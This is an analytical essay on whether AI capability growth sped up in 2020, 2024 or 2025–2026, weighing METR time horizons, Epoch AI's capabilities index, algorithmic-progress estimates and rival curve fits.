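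In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the contribution of better methods from more than 200 test results for models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. They valued the transformer at nearly two years of this progress, which is a lot for one invention but a small part of the decade's total. They attributed more of the overall improvement to growth in compute than to better methods, and Epoch AI puts the share due to larger scale at about two-thirds.

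In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues gave the transformer a much larger role. They started from an estimate, based on the 2024 study, that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed individual innovations from small models to see how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested explained a gain of less than 10-fold, and others described in the literature explained less than another 10-fold, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

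They found much of it when they compared models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the previous standard design for language, grew as both designs received more compute. Suppose the older design reaches a loss of a·C^(−α) with compute C, and the transformer reaches b·C^(−β), where β is larger than α. To match a transformer trained with C, the older design needs:

C_old = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α)

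The transformer's advantage is C_old / C, which grows in proportion to C^(β/α − 1). If β were 1.2 times α, a figure chosen only for illustration, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the advantage by about 1.6. GPT-3 used 42,000 times as much compute as the first transformer, so the advantage would have grown more than eightfold.

When Gundlach and colleagues included effects of this kind, they could account for a roughly 6,900-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. This figure is less certain than the finding that the advantage grows with size, because it extends results from small experiments to much larger models.

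If they are right, the cases for 2017 and 2020 are hard to separate. Google's researchers had the better design in 2017, but most of its value appeared only when developers trained it with far more compute, and GPT-3 was the largest demonstration up to that point. It is also harder to say how much progress came from ideas and how much from spending, because the design's value depended on the spending.

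Other improvements have followed. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon, a newer rule for adjusting a model's parameters, needed about half the compute of the usual method. But the yearly efficiency gain that Astral Codex Ten uses and the eight-month halving time are both averages over many changes, so they don't show a particular change in 2020.

### Investment and publications

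Investment in AI companies rose in 2020, but by less than in 2021. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* put the 2020 increase in private investment at 9.3%. Total investment, which includes mergers and share offerings, rose 40% to $67.9 billion. The 2022 edition reported that private investment more than doubled in 2021, to $93.5 billion. That increase may not have been a delayed response to GPT-3, since venture capital boomed in almost every industry that year. It probably wasn't a lasting change in growth either, because the 2023 edition reported that private AI investment fell by 26.7% in 2022. The figures also cover everything from driverless cars to medical software, so they are a poor measure of enthusiasm for language models.

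Publication sped up in 2020, when the number of AI articles in academic journals grew by 34.5%, compared with 19.6% the year before, according to the 2021 edition. But journals take months to publish an article, so researchers had written many of the year's papers before GPT-3 came out. The faster growth did not last. In the 2024 edition, which counts more kinds of publication, the yearly total rose from about 88,000 in 2010 to 240,000 in 2022, but it grew by only 1.1% in the final year.

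O'Neill and colleagues calculated doubling times for several measures of AI investment and research, and found that many grew faster than Moore's law. They fitted a single exponential to each measure, which gives an average growth rate but cannot show whether growth changed pace in 2020 or any other year.

The clearest surge in spending came in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, grew almost eightfold that year to $25.2 billion, according to the AI Index's 2024 edition. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips also grew about sixfold in 2023, and has since grown about 2.5-fold a year.

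## Did AI ability jump or speed up in 2020?

Training compute grew at about its usual pace in 2020, but AI ability could still have jumped or begun to improve faster. Better methods could have raised ability faster than compute grew, or extra compute could have begun to improve ability more once models passed a certain size. Testing for this requires a measure that covers enough models from before and after May 2020. The two best-known measures do not, because Epoch AI's index starts after GPT-3 and METR's time horizons include only three models from before 2023. Records of how well models predict text go back much further, although people disagree about how closely text prediction tracks ability.

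### How METR measures a time horizon

No ordinary benchmark can compare GPT-2 with current models, because the tests that challenged GPT-2 are too easy for current models and current tests are far too hard for GPT-2. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, Rein describes METR's motivation as "trying to have a Y-axis". METR used human working time as the unit.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to pick which of four files probably contains a password, while the longest take an expert up to 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary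 average does. They estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the model's results, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is typically about a fifth of its time horizon, which implies a β of about 0.86. A model with that β would complete 64% of tasks half as long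 as its horizon and 36% of tasks twice as long.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. For models from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 196.5 days. Growth since 2023 has been faster.

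A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish much sooner. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and a model may do much better or worse on any one of them. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

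### GPT-3 on METR's line

The site *AI Doubling Rate* lists METR's original estimates for the earliest models. The table adds METR's original figure for the first GPT-4 and the doubling time that each step implies.

| Model | Release date | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | 248 days |
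| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 36.3 seconds | 323 days |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 115 days |

GPT-3 falls almost exactly on the long-run trend. A straight line through 11 of METR's original estimates, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, has a doubling time of 206 days and passes through 8.2 seconds on the day OpenAI announced GPT-3. METR's estimate for GPT-3 is 8.9 seconds, which is less than a month ahead of the line. If the line is fitted without GPT-3, the model is about five weeks ahead. The doubling times in the table don't show a speed-up in 2020 either, since growth was slower in the two years after GPT-3 than in the year before it.

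But these early estimates are much less reliable than the later ones. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 by the time METR ran its tests, so Kwa and colleagues tested davinci-002, which OpenAI advertised as an equivalent replacement, and gave it GPT-3's release date. Davinci-002 succeeded on 65% of the 66 shortest tasks and on none of the longer ones. GPT-2 succeeded on 40% of the short tasks, but it could not read enough text at once to attempt the longer ones, so METR gave it zero for those.

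Both horizons therefore depend on 66 small tasks, most of which take a person between 2 and 15 seconds. METR wrote them to extend its series back before 2023, and its own staff set the human times. Many are multiple-choice questions that a model can get right a quarter of the time by guessing, but METR fitted its curve as if guessing never works. Kwa and colleagues note that this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. It probably inflates GPT-2's horizon more, because GPT-2 got more of its correct answers by guessing, so a correction would make the step up to GPT-3 look larger.

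A modest error in GPT-2's estimated horizon of 2.4 seconds would greatly change the doubling time before GPT-3. It would be 162 days if the true horizon was 1.2 seconds and 526 days if the true horizon was 4.8 seconds.

GPT-3.5's horizon is even harder to estimate. The model completed 95% of the short tasks and 1% of the main set of longer ones, so its horizon lies somewhere in between, where METR has few tasks. If it was two minutes rather than the estimated 36 seconds, horizons doubled every 175 days between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of every 323.

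Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their line than in any one horizon, because a set of tasks that is too easy or too hard shifts all the models together. This is less reassuring for the period around 2020, because the first three models' horizons depend almost entirely on the short tasks and the later models' on the long ones. A mismatch between the two sets could therefore change the slope where they meet. METR checked this by fitting a trend to the 2023–2025 models using only the longer tasks and extending it backwards. The result agreed with the full trend within the margin of error. But METR did not retest the first three models for its 2026 update, and joined their old estimates to the new ones. The update also cut the first GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, which lengthens the last doubling time in the table to 144 days.

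The main problem with the early period is too few models, rather than too few tasks. GPT-3's range has more tasks than the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 fell. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks covered that later range.

Equal increases in human task time also don't always mean equal increases in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily on either side of that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was well below that range, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 entered it, so part of the fast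 growth in horizons in 2022 and 2023 may not reflect faster growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### How many years ahead was GPT-3?

For a score that falls as models improve, such as loss, AI Impacts' measure of a jump is:

J = (expected loss − actual loss) / r

Here r is the yearly fall in loss before the event, and the expected loss is what the old trend predicts for that date. J is how many years ahead of the trend the new model was.

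The Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text, is a useful test case because researchers had used it for years before GPT-3. It was also one of the few standard tests of text prediction that were fair to use on GPT-3. Brown and colleagues skipped the Wikipedia-based tests because GPT-3 had trained on Wikipedia. Researchers usually report results as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 20 equally likely words.

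| Model | Date | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network by Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals | September 2014 | 78.4 | 4.36 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 35.8 | 3.58 |
| A version of BERT adapted to this test | April 2019 | 31.3 | 3.44 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 20.5 | 3.02 |

From the 2014 network to GPT-2, the loss fell by about 0.18 a year. At that rate it would have reached 3.35 by May 2020, but GPT-3's loss was 0.33 lower, a lead of 1.9 years of progress. If the trend line runs through the adapted BERT instead of GPT-2, that lead shrinks to about one year. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on huge collections of web text, while the 2014 network was trained only on the Penn Treebank itself.

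A lead of one or two years is a jump, but a tiny one compared with the jumps of a century in AI Impacts' survey. The size of the lead also depends on the scale used to measure performance. In raw perplexity, extending the old trend gives 23.5 for May 2020, so GPT-3 was only about four months ahead.

On LAMBADA, the last-word test, the record rose from GPT-2's 63.2% in February 2019 to 68.0% a year later. GPT-3's best score of 86.4% was about 3.5 years ahead of that pace, but its score of 76.2% when given no examples was only 1.4 years ahead. Neither figure is precise, because the trend is based on only two earlier scores. On some other tests, GPT-3 did not beat the record.

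### Christiano, Yudkowsky and Branwen

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about GPT-3 as part of a larger disagreement about how AI will progress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to become more useful in fairly small steps, so that a slightly weaker system precedes every very powerful one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects some steps to be sudden and very large. If GPT-3 broke the trend, that would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

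Yudkowsky thought many abilities had seemed to "click" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that this had surprised people who expected smooth progress. Christiano replied that GPT-3 felt "much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer's", meaning it was the sort of advance he already expected.

Yudkowsky did not dispute that some quantities had changed smoothly, but he argued that smooth changes can have abrupt effects. In a nuclear reactor, for example, each generation of neutrons produces the next. The reaction dies out if every 1,000 neutrons produce 999, but keeps growing if they produce 1,001. He also argued that people can always find a straight line after the event, because by then they know which graph to draw.

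This is a fair complaint about hindsight, but it applies to both sides. Christiano pointed out that someone who expects frequent surprises should be willing to say beforehand where they are likely, and he offered to bet on almost any measure Yudkowsky chose. He attributed the jumps that do occur to well-funded laboratories entering areas where others have spent little. Such a laboratory can move several years ahead at once, but these leads should become rarer as spending rises everywhere. GPT-3 fits this account fairly well, since OpenAI's unusual spending on a single language model put it one or two years ahead at predicting text.

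The two men did find one forecast on which they clearly disagreed. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave around a 1% chance that it would happen in 2024. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's openness to surprising progress, but it has little bearing on whether 2020 was a turning point.

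Yudkowsky, the participant most impressed by GPT-3's suddenness, was not claiming that progress had sped up around 2020. When Christiano proposed comparing the rate of progress from year to year, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" His rough feeling was that AI had moved faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020.

In the comments, Gwern Branwen criticized the use of text prediction as a measure. He argued that a chart of Penn Treebank scores could show that GPT-3 was a year or two early, but not which abilities it would have or how much money it would make. He had warned in 2020 that benchmark graphs give a poor sense of what GPT-3 is like to use. He thought GPT-3 mattered because the trend continued when many people expected it to stop. That is compatible with Christiano's position, since a continuing trend is not a discontinuity.

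Some evidence links better text prediction to better performance on other measures. In January 2020, Google researchers found that people's ratings of how sensible and specific a chatbot's replies were rose almost in step with improvements in its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. GPT-3's average benchmark score also rose smoothly with model size, though its arithmetic score did not. Text prediction therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to average ability but a poor guide to when a particular skill will appear. Someone who calls GPT-3 a discontinuity because of a particular skill is in effect proposing a threshold date.

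### Refuted, or impossible to detect?

The evidence counts fairly strongly against a large jump. If GPT-3 had been five years ahead of its time, its time horizon would have been about an hour, nearly nine doublings above the trend. No plausible error in METR's short tasks could explain a gap that large, because the model tested failed every task longer than half a minute. The Penn Treebank scores also rule out a five-year lead in text prediction. They are consistent with a jump of one or two years. METR's series neither confirms nor excludes a jump that small, because a two-year lead would be less than four doublings and the early estimates are unreliable.

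METR's data cannot test whether growth changed pace at GPT-3, because GPT-2 is the only earlier model. If two joined lines are fitted with the corner at GPT-3, the first passes exactly through GPT-2, so any error in GPT-2's estimated horizon appears as a change in growth. On METR's figures, horizons doubled every 248 days before GPT-3 and every 187 days on average between GPT-3 and o3, which looks like a modest speed-up. If GPT-2's horizon were half METR's estimate, the same calculation would show a slowdown, and if it were double, growth would be almost three times as fast after 2020 as before. Even if the speed-up is real, these figures are a poor reason to date it to 2020, since the first two years after GPT-3 show the slowest growth in the table.

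Text-prediction data are more likely to answer the question. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses more than 200 models tested on the Penn Treebank or on Wikipedia text to estimate how quickly training methods improve. But its data set also has enough models, with many from before GPT-3 and many from after it, to search properly for a break in the trend in prediction error. Until someone finds such a break there, the ability data neither rule out a speed-up in 2020 nor give evidence for one.

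## Did AI progress speed up in 2024 instead?

Unlike 2020, 2024 has plenty of ability measurements from both before and after it. On Epoch AI's index, the best scores have risen about twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and METR's time horizons also started growing faster that year. Reasoning models are an obvious candidate for the cause, but most estimates put the change several months before OpenAI released the first public one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

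### How the ECI places models on one scale

The ECI can compare models that took different tests because it estimates the difficulty of each benchmark along with the ability of each model. Ho and colleagues use this equation:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty.

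Suppose that α is 1 for two tests and that the easier one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73% on the easy test, so its capability is 1. A better model scores 98% on the easy test, so its capability is 4. It scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 4. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 88%, so its capability is 6. It is 5 units ahead of the old model, although the two have no test in common.

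Ho and colleagues solved for all these values at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On the published index, which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks, one original unit equals about 24 points. The equation doesn't include release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force scores to rise steadily over time.

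Its main weakness is describing each model with a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its overall capability predicts, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds the index with four separate abilities, including scientific knowledge and the ability to act as an agent. If developers shift their focus from one kind of ability to another, and new benchmarks are designed to test the new focus, a combined index could change pace even though no single ability was improving faster.

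### The break of April 2024

To look for a change in pace, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and kept only the 17 models that had set a record. It fitted two joined lines, trying 5,000 dates for the point where they meet, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. On a benchmark as steep as WinoGrande, the earlier pace multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.4 a year, and the later pace by about 1.9.

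Two lines had a lower BIC than one (47.0 against 50.4), as they did in about 80% of 2,000 resampled data sets. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, so it is fairly certain that progress sped up. The date of the change is much less certain, with a range from March 2023 to August 2024.

Ho and colleagues ran a similar search on their own version of the data and also found a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 afterwards, or roughly 8 and 16 points on the ECI's scale. This 1.95-fold speed-up is just short of the twofold threshold they had set for calling a change an acceleration. The two analyses share most of their benchmarks and models, so this result is not independent confirmation.

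Ho and colleagues found in simulations that the search method often detects bends that don't exist, but this bend is visible without it. A straight line from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 passes through 138 points in April 2024, when the record was 127. GPT-3.5's score is very uncertain, but even with the lowest score in its range, the line would pass through 132, still above the record.

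The speed-up looks larger partly because progress was slow just before it. The record rose by about 7 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and then by only 1.5 points in the next 13 months. If GPT-4 was ahead of the earlier trend, some of the progress in 2024 was a return to that trend. That cannot explain most of the speed-up, though, because the faster pace has lasted about two years.

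### METR's revised time horizons

In January 2026, METR re-estimated its time horizons with the expanded set of tasks. The table gives METR's estimates of their doubling time in three overlapping periods, and the yearly growth that the newer estimates imply.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks | Growth per year, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
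| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

On both sets of tasks, growth is faster when measured from a later starting date. Either a single break or a gradual speed-up would produce this pattern. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the newer figure since 2023 but no range for the one since 2024, which is based on few models.

The figures also depend on the choice of tasks. Expanding the task set shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mainly because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The March 2023 version has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the expanded set, so GPT-4 hardly improved between March and November. METR's record therefore shows the same pause as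 the ECI.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers them an improvement overall. The set includes 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR measured the human time for only five of them and estimated the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, which may explain some of the speed-up. The best models crossed most of that range in 2024. On the expanded tasks, horizons rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling roughly every 80 days. They then doubled every 113 days, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is still much faster than the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, so the small rise in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes can explain only part of the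 speed-up.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves, including several that speed up gradually, using data mostly from 2023 onwards. In the table, y is the measure of ability, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

| Curve | Equation | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant progress |
| Separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for all others | A possible jump and a new rate |
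| Joined lines | One line, or two that meet, whichever has the lower BIC | At most one break, with no jump |
| Logarithmic speed-up | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Progress that speeds up ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A gradual speed-up whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | A rate that grows by a constant percentage |
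| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite ability at the date t₀ |

Epoch AI applied these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code to solve classification problems.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. It then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also repeated the ranking with some of the data left out, to check whether the result depended on one or two models.

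The analysts also selected the data in four different ways, and the broad result was the same each time. In one, they drew a smooth path between successive records and compared the curves day by day, so that more frequent model releases would not look like faster progress.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. In that fit, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any one measure, several of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The study is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up at a particular moment.

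Epoch AI's September 2026 update of the comparison for the ECI helps to explain why separate lines fit well. The highest score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. When o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the other models' rate. Companies also kept releasing models without reasoning until early 2025, so the two kinds overlapped for several months, which a single curve cannot describe.

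The analysts drew the separate lines with hindsight, since by 2026 they knew that reasoning models had become important. The comparison also ends in February 2025, because Epoch AI counts every model after that month's GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Nobody can check whether non-reasoning models would have continued at 6 points a year.

### Is the speed-up general?

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in recent training. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so this comparison could easily miss a real change.

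The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test mathematics and programming. A computer can check a mathematical answer or test a program, which makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

WeirdML complicates this explanation because it is also a programming test. The difference may be between tasks that companies trained their models for and tasks they didn't, even within a single subject.

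In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus similarly objects that METR's chart covers only software tasks and requires only a 50% success rate, so it shows neither general intelligence nor reliability. This limits what a speed-up in time horizons can show, but it doesn't cast doubt on the speed-up for the tasks that METR tests. The ECI covers more kinds of ability, and its growth also sped up, although Ho and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics and reasoning tests probably have too much influence on it.

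### Did it begin before reasoning models?

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, the trend should have changed in September 2024 or later. Epoch AI's best estimate of when the ECI sped up is five months too early, and even the latest date in its 90% range is three weeks before o1-preview's release. In METR's original series, Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of 40% in October 2024.

Other work on METR's series puts the change earlier. A forum user refitted two joined lines thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. The middle 90% of the estimated breakpoints ran from the start of 2023 to mid-May 2024, all before o1-preview, with a median in late April. Many estimates cluster just before the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, which suggests that one or two models largely determine the date.

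But these early dates are partly a result of the method, which fits two joined lines and so cannot show a jump. If progress jumped in September 2024 and was faster from then on, the best-fitting joined lines would meet before September to account for the jump. For example, in Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the line for reasoning models, extended backwards, meets the line for other models in early February 2024, seven months before any public reasoning model existed. A breakpoint in the spring of 2024 is therefore compatible with a change that began in the autumn.

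Even so, reasoning models explain only part of the speed-up, because models without reasoning sped up too. In the September 2026 data, the record among models without reasoning rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which was released at the end of February 2024. It rose by 11 points in the following year, which ended with GPT-4.5. The line of 6 points a year averages this slow period and this fast one, so GPT-4 is about 3 points above it, Claude 3 Opus nearly 3 points below and GPT-4.5 about 2 points above.

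Each of these scores has a margin of error of several points, and GPT-4's may be too high. But the scores of the nine record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 climb fairly steadily from below the line to above it, and random errors alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Something was probably improving ordinary models during 2024, before or alongside the new practice of reasoning at length.

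### Possible causes

Larger training runs are an unlikely cause of the speed-up, because training compute did not start growing faster in 2024. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, came too early to be the cause, since OpenAI's InstructGPT already used it in January 2022.

Reasoning itself fits the jump of September 2024 well, since it would raise scores as soon as models with it came out. These models use more computing power on each question, so they can solve problems they would otherwise get wrong. But this does not explain why models without reasoning also improved faster.

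Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is the best candidate for explaining both. Developers used it to train reasoning models, but they could also have used it to make ordinary models better at programming and mathematics, which would explain why the clearest gains are in those subjects. The timing is hard to establish because companies disclose little about their training methods. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, how much of this training went into Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Better training data could also have helped in the same period, and is just as hard to date.

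Within the same few months, companies began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and longer written reasoning. Epoch AI does not try to separate these causes, and its distinction between reasoning models and others partly reflects all three.

The cause matters because it affects how long the faster rate can last. In its notes on training compute, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about a tenth as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for its initial training. A slide from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 three months later implies that the two amounts were equal for that model. When reinforcement learning used a small share of the computing power, a company could expand it tenfold without spending much more overall. Once the share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. If its rapid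 expansion caused the speed-up, progress should eventually slow down.

Changes in measurement could also explain some of the speed-up, as Lewis suspects. New benchmarks can alter the ECI, but they are less likely to explain METR's results since 2023, because METR tested all those models on essentially the same expanded set of tasks. The mathematics index also provides some evidence that the speed-up is real, since Epoch AI built it from answers to individual questions and adjusted for their difficulty. However, it is not fully independent of the ECI, because the two share some benchmarks.

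### The plateau forecast

The two-part model that Ge and colleagues published in February 2026 offers a different account of 2024. Reasoning took over as the basic ability of language models ran out of room to improve, and reasoning will run out of room too. The equation for the time horizon is:

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

B and R are the S-curves for basic ability and reasoning, and the two γs are constants. R is zero for models without reasoning.

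When Ge and colleagues fitted this model to METR's original data, they found inflection points at 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Their forecast follows METR's exponential trend until early July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is a new breakthrough. They call it a plausible alternative rather than a firm prediction, and they tested the fit on the same data they used to make it.

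METR rejects S-curves for its data because it has seen no slowdown. Without a slowdown, small changes in the data can change the curve's estimated ceiling enormously.

The ECI adds to the evidence against their simpler model, the single S-curve, in which time horizons at most double after June 2025. The ECI record rose from 147.5 to 162.5 between 10 June 2025 and 9 June 2026. Under Ho and colleagues' approximate formula for converting capability into time horizons, that gain corresponds to a roughly tenfold increase.

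The two-part model is harder to test, because its forecast diverges from METR's trend just as METR's tasks become too easy. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's chart therefore could not show whether a plateau began in July.

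The ECI can still measure the newest models. Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model in Epoch AI's data through mid-August beat it. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.6 in July. This may suggest a plateau, but there was a similar pause the year before, when the record rose by only 0.3 points between August and October 2025 and then by almost 5 points by mid-December. Epoch AI's 90% prediction range for a new record in mid-August 2026 was 161.2 to 169.9, so 162.5 was low but not surprising.

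More recent evidence gives less support to the plateau. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi reports that METR, in an investigation at Anthropic published in November 2026, estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate was based partly on unreleased models. Reasoning could still level off later, but the slowdown that the two-part model predicted for the second half of 2026 is not yet visible.

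### Which curve since 2024?

Showing that the trend changed is easier than determining its shape since then. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the expanded task results with a model that estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty, so tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The paper compares four paths for ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling.

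All four curves fit about equally well. On the straight line, which represents exponential growth in horizons, the doubling time is 4.3 months (95% range 3.7 to 5.1). The forecasts differ much more than the fits. The average date for a one-month horizon is November 2027 on the quadratic and September 2028 on the straight line, while the curve with a ceiling almost never reaches one month. The power law allows growth to be slower or faster than exponential, and the data favoured faster.

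This result mostly concerns the period after the change of trend, though it is sometimes treated as a reason to doubt any claim that the trend changed. The main analysis leaves out models from before 2023. When the reanalysis adds them, a kink appears around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a single smooth curve fits it poorly. A METR researcher replied that most of the curves that fit the recent data would also fit the record back to 2019 poorly. The reanalysis did not test a trend with a break, so it does not show how much better one would fit.

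## Did the decisive speed-up come in late 2025 or 2026?

Some people date the decisive change later, to the months when AI began to do much of the work of building AI. The first public evidence concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026 but withheld from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, includes a test of whether the company's progress had sped up.

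### One model, three slope ratios

For this test, Anthropic built its own version of the ECI and called it the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. The analysts kept only the Anthropic models that had set a company record, fitted a line on each side of a breakpoint, and divided one slope by the other:

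slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it

They did this three times, placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

A simplified calculation explains the wide range. Suppose that all the earlier models lie exactly on one line and that the new model is ahead of that line by a lead of ℓ months. If the breakpoint model came out T months before the new one, a straight line between the two has a slope ratio of:

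R = 1 + ℓ/T

With a lead of six months, R is 4 if the breakpoint is two months back, 2.5 if four months back and 1.75 if eight months back. A single model six months ahead of trend could therefore produce a range much like Anthropic's. The ratio cannot show whether the rate of progress changed, because a one-time jump looks the same as a trend break until more models are released.

Anthropic made a similar point and said it did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend. The score for Mythos Preview was also imprecise, because few benchmarks were hard enough to test the model properly.

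Claude Opus 4.7, which followed, fell on the old trend. If the rate had doubled, a later model should also have been above that trend, so this result favours a jump. It is weak evidence, though, because a company can choose to sell a smaller model than the best one it can build. Zvi accepts that the public models alone fit a jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in the rate. Deciding between a jump and a faster rate required data on models that Anthropic had not released.

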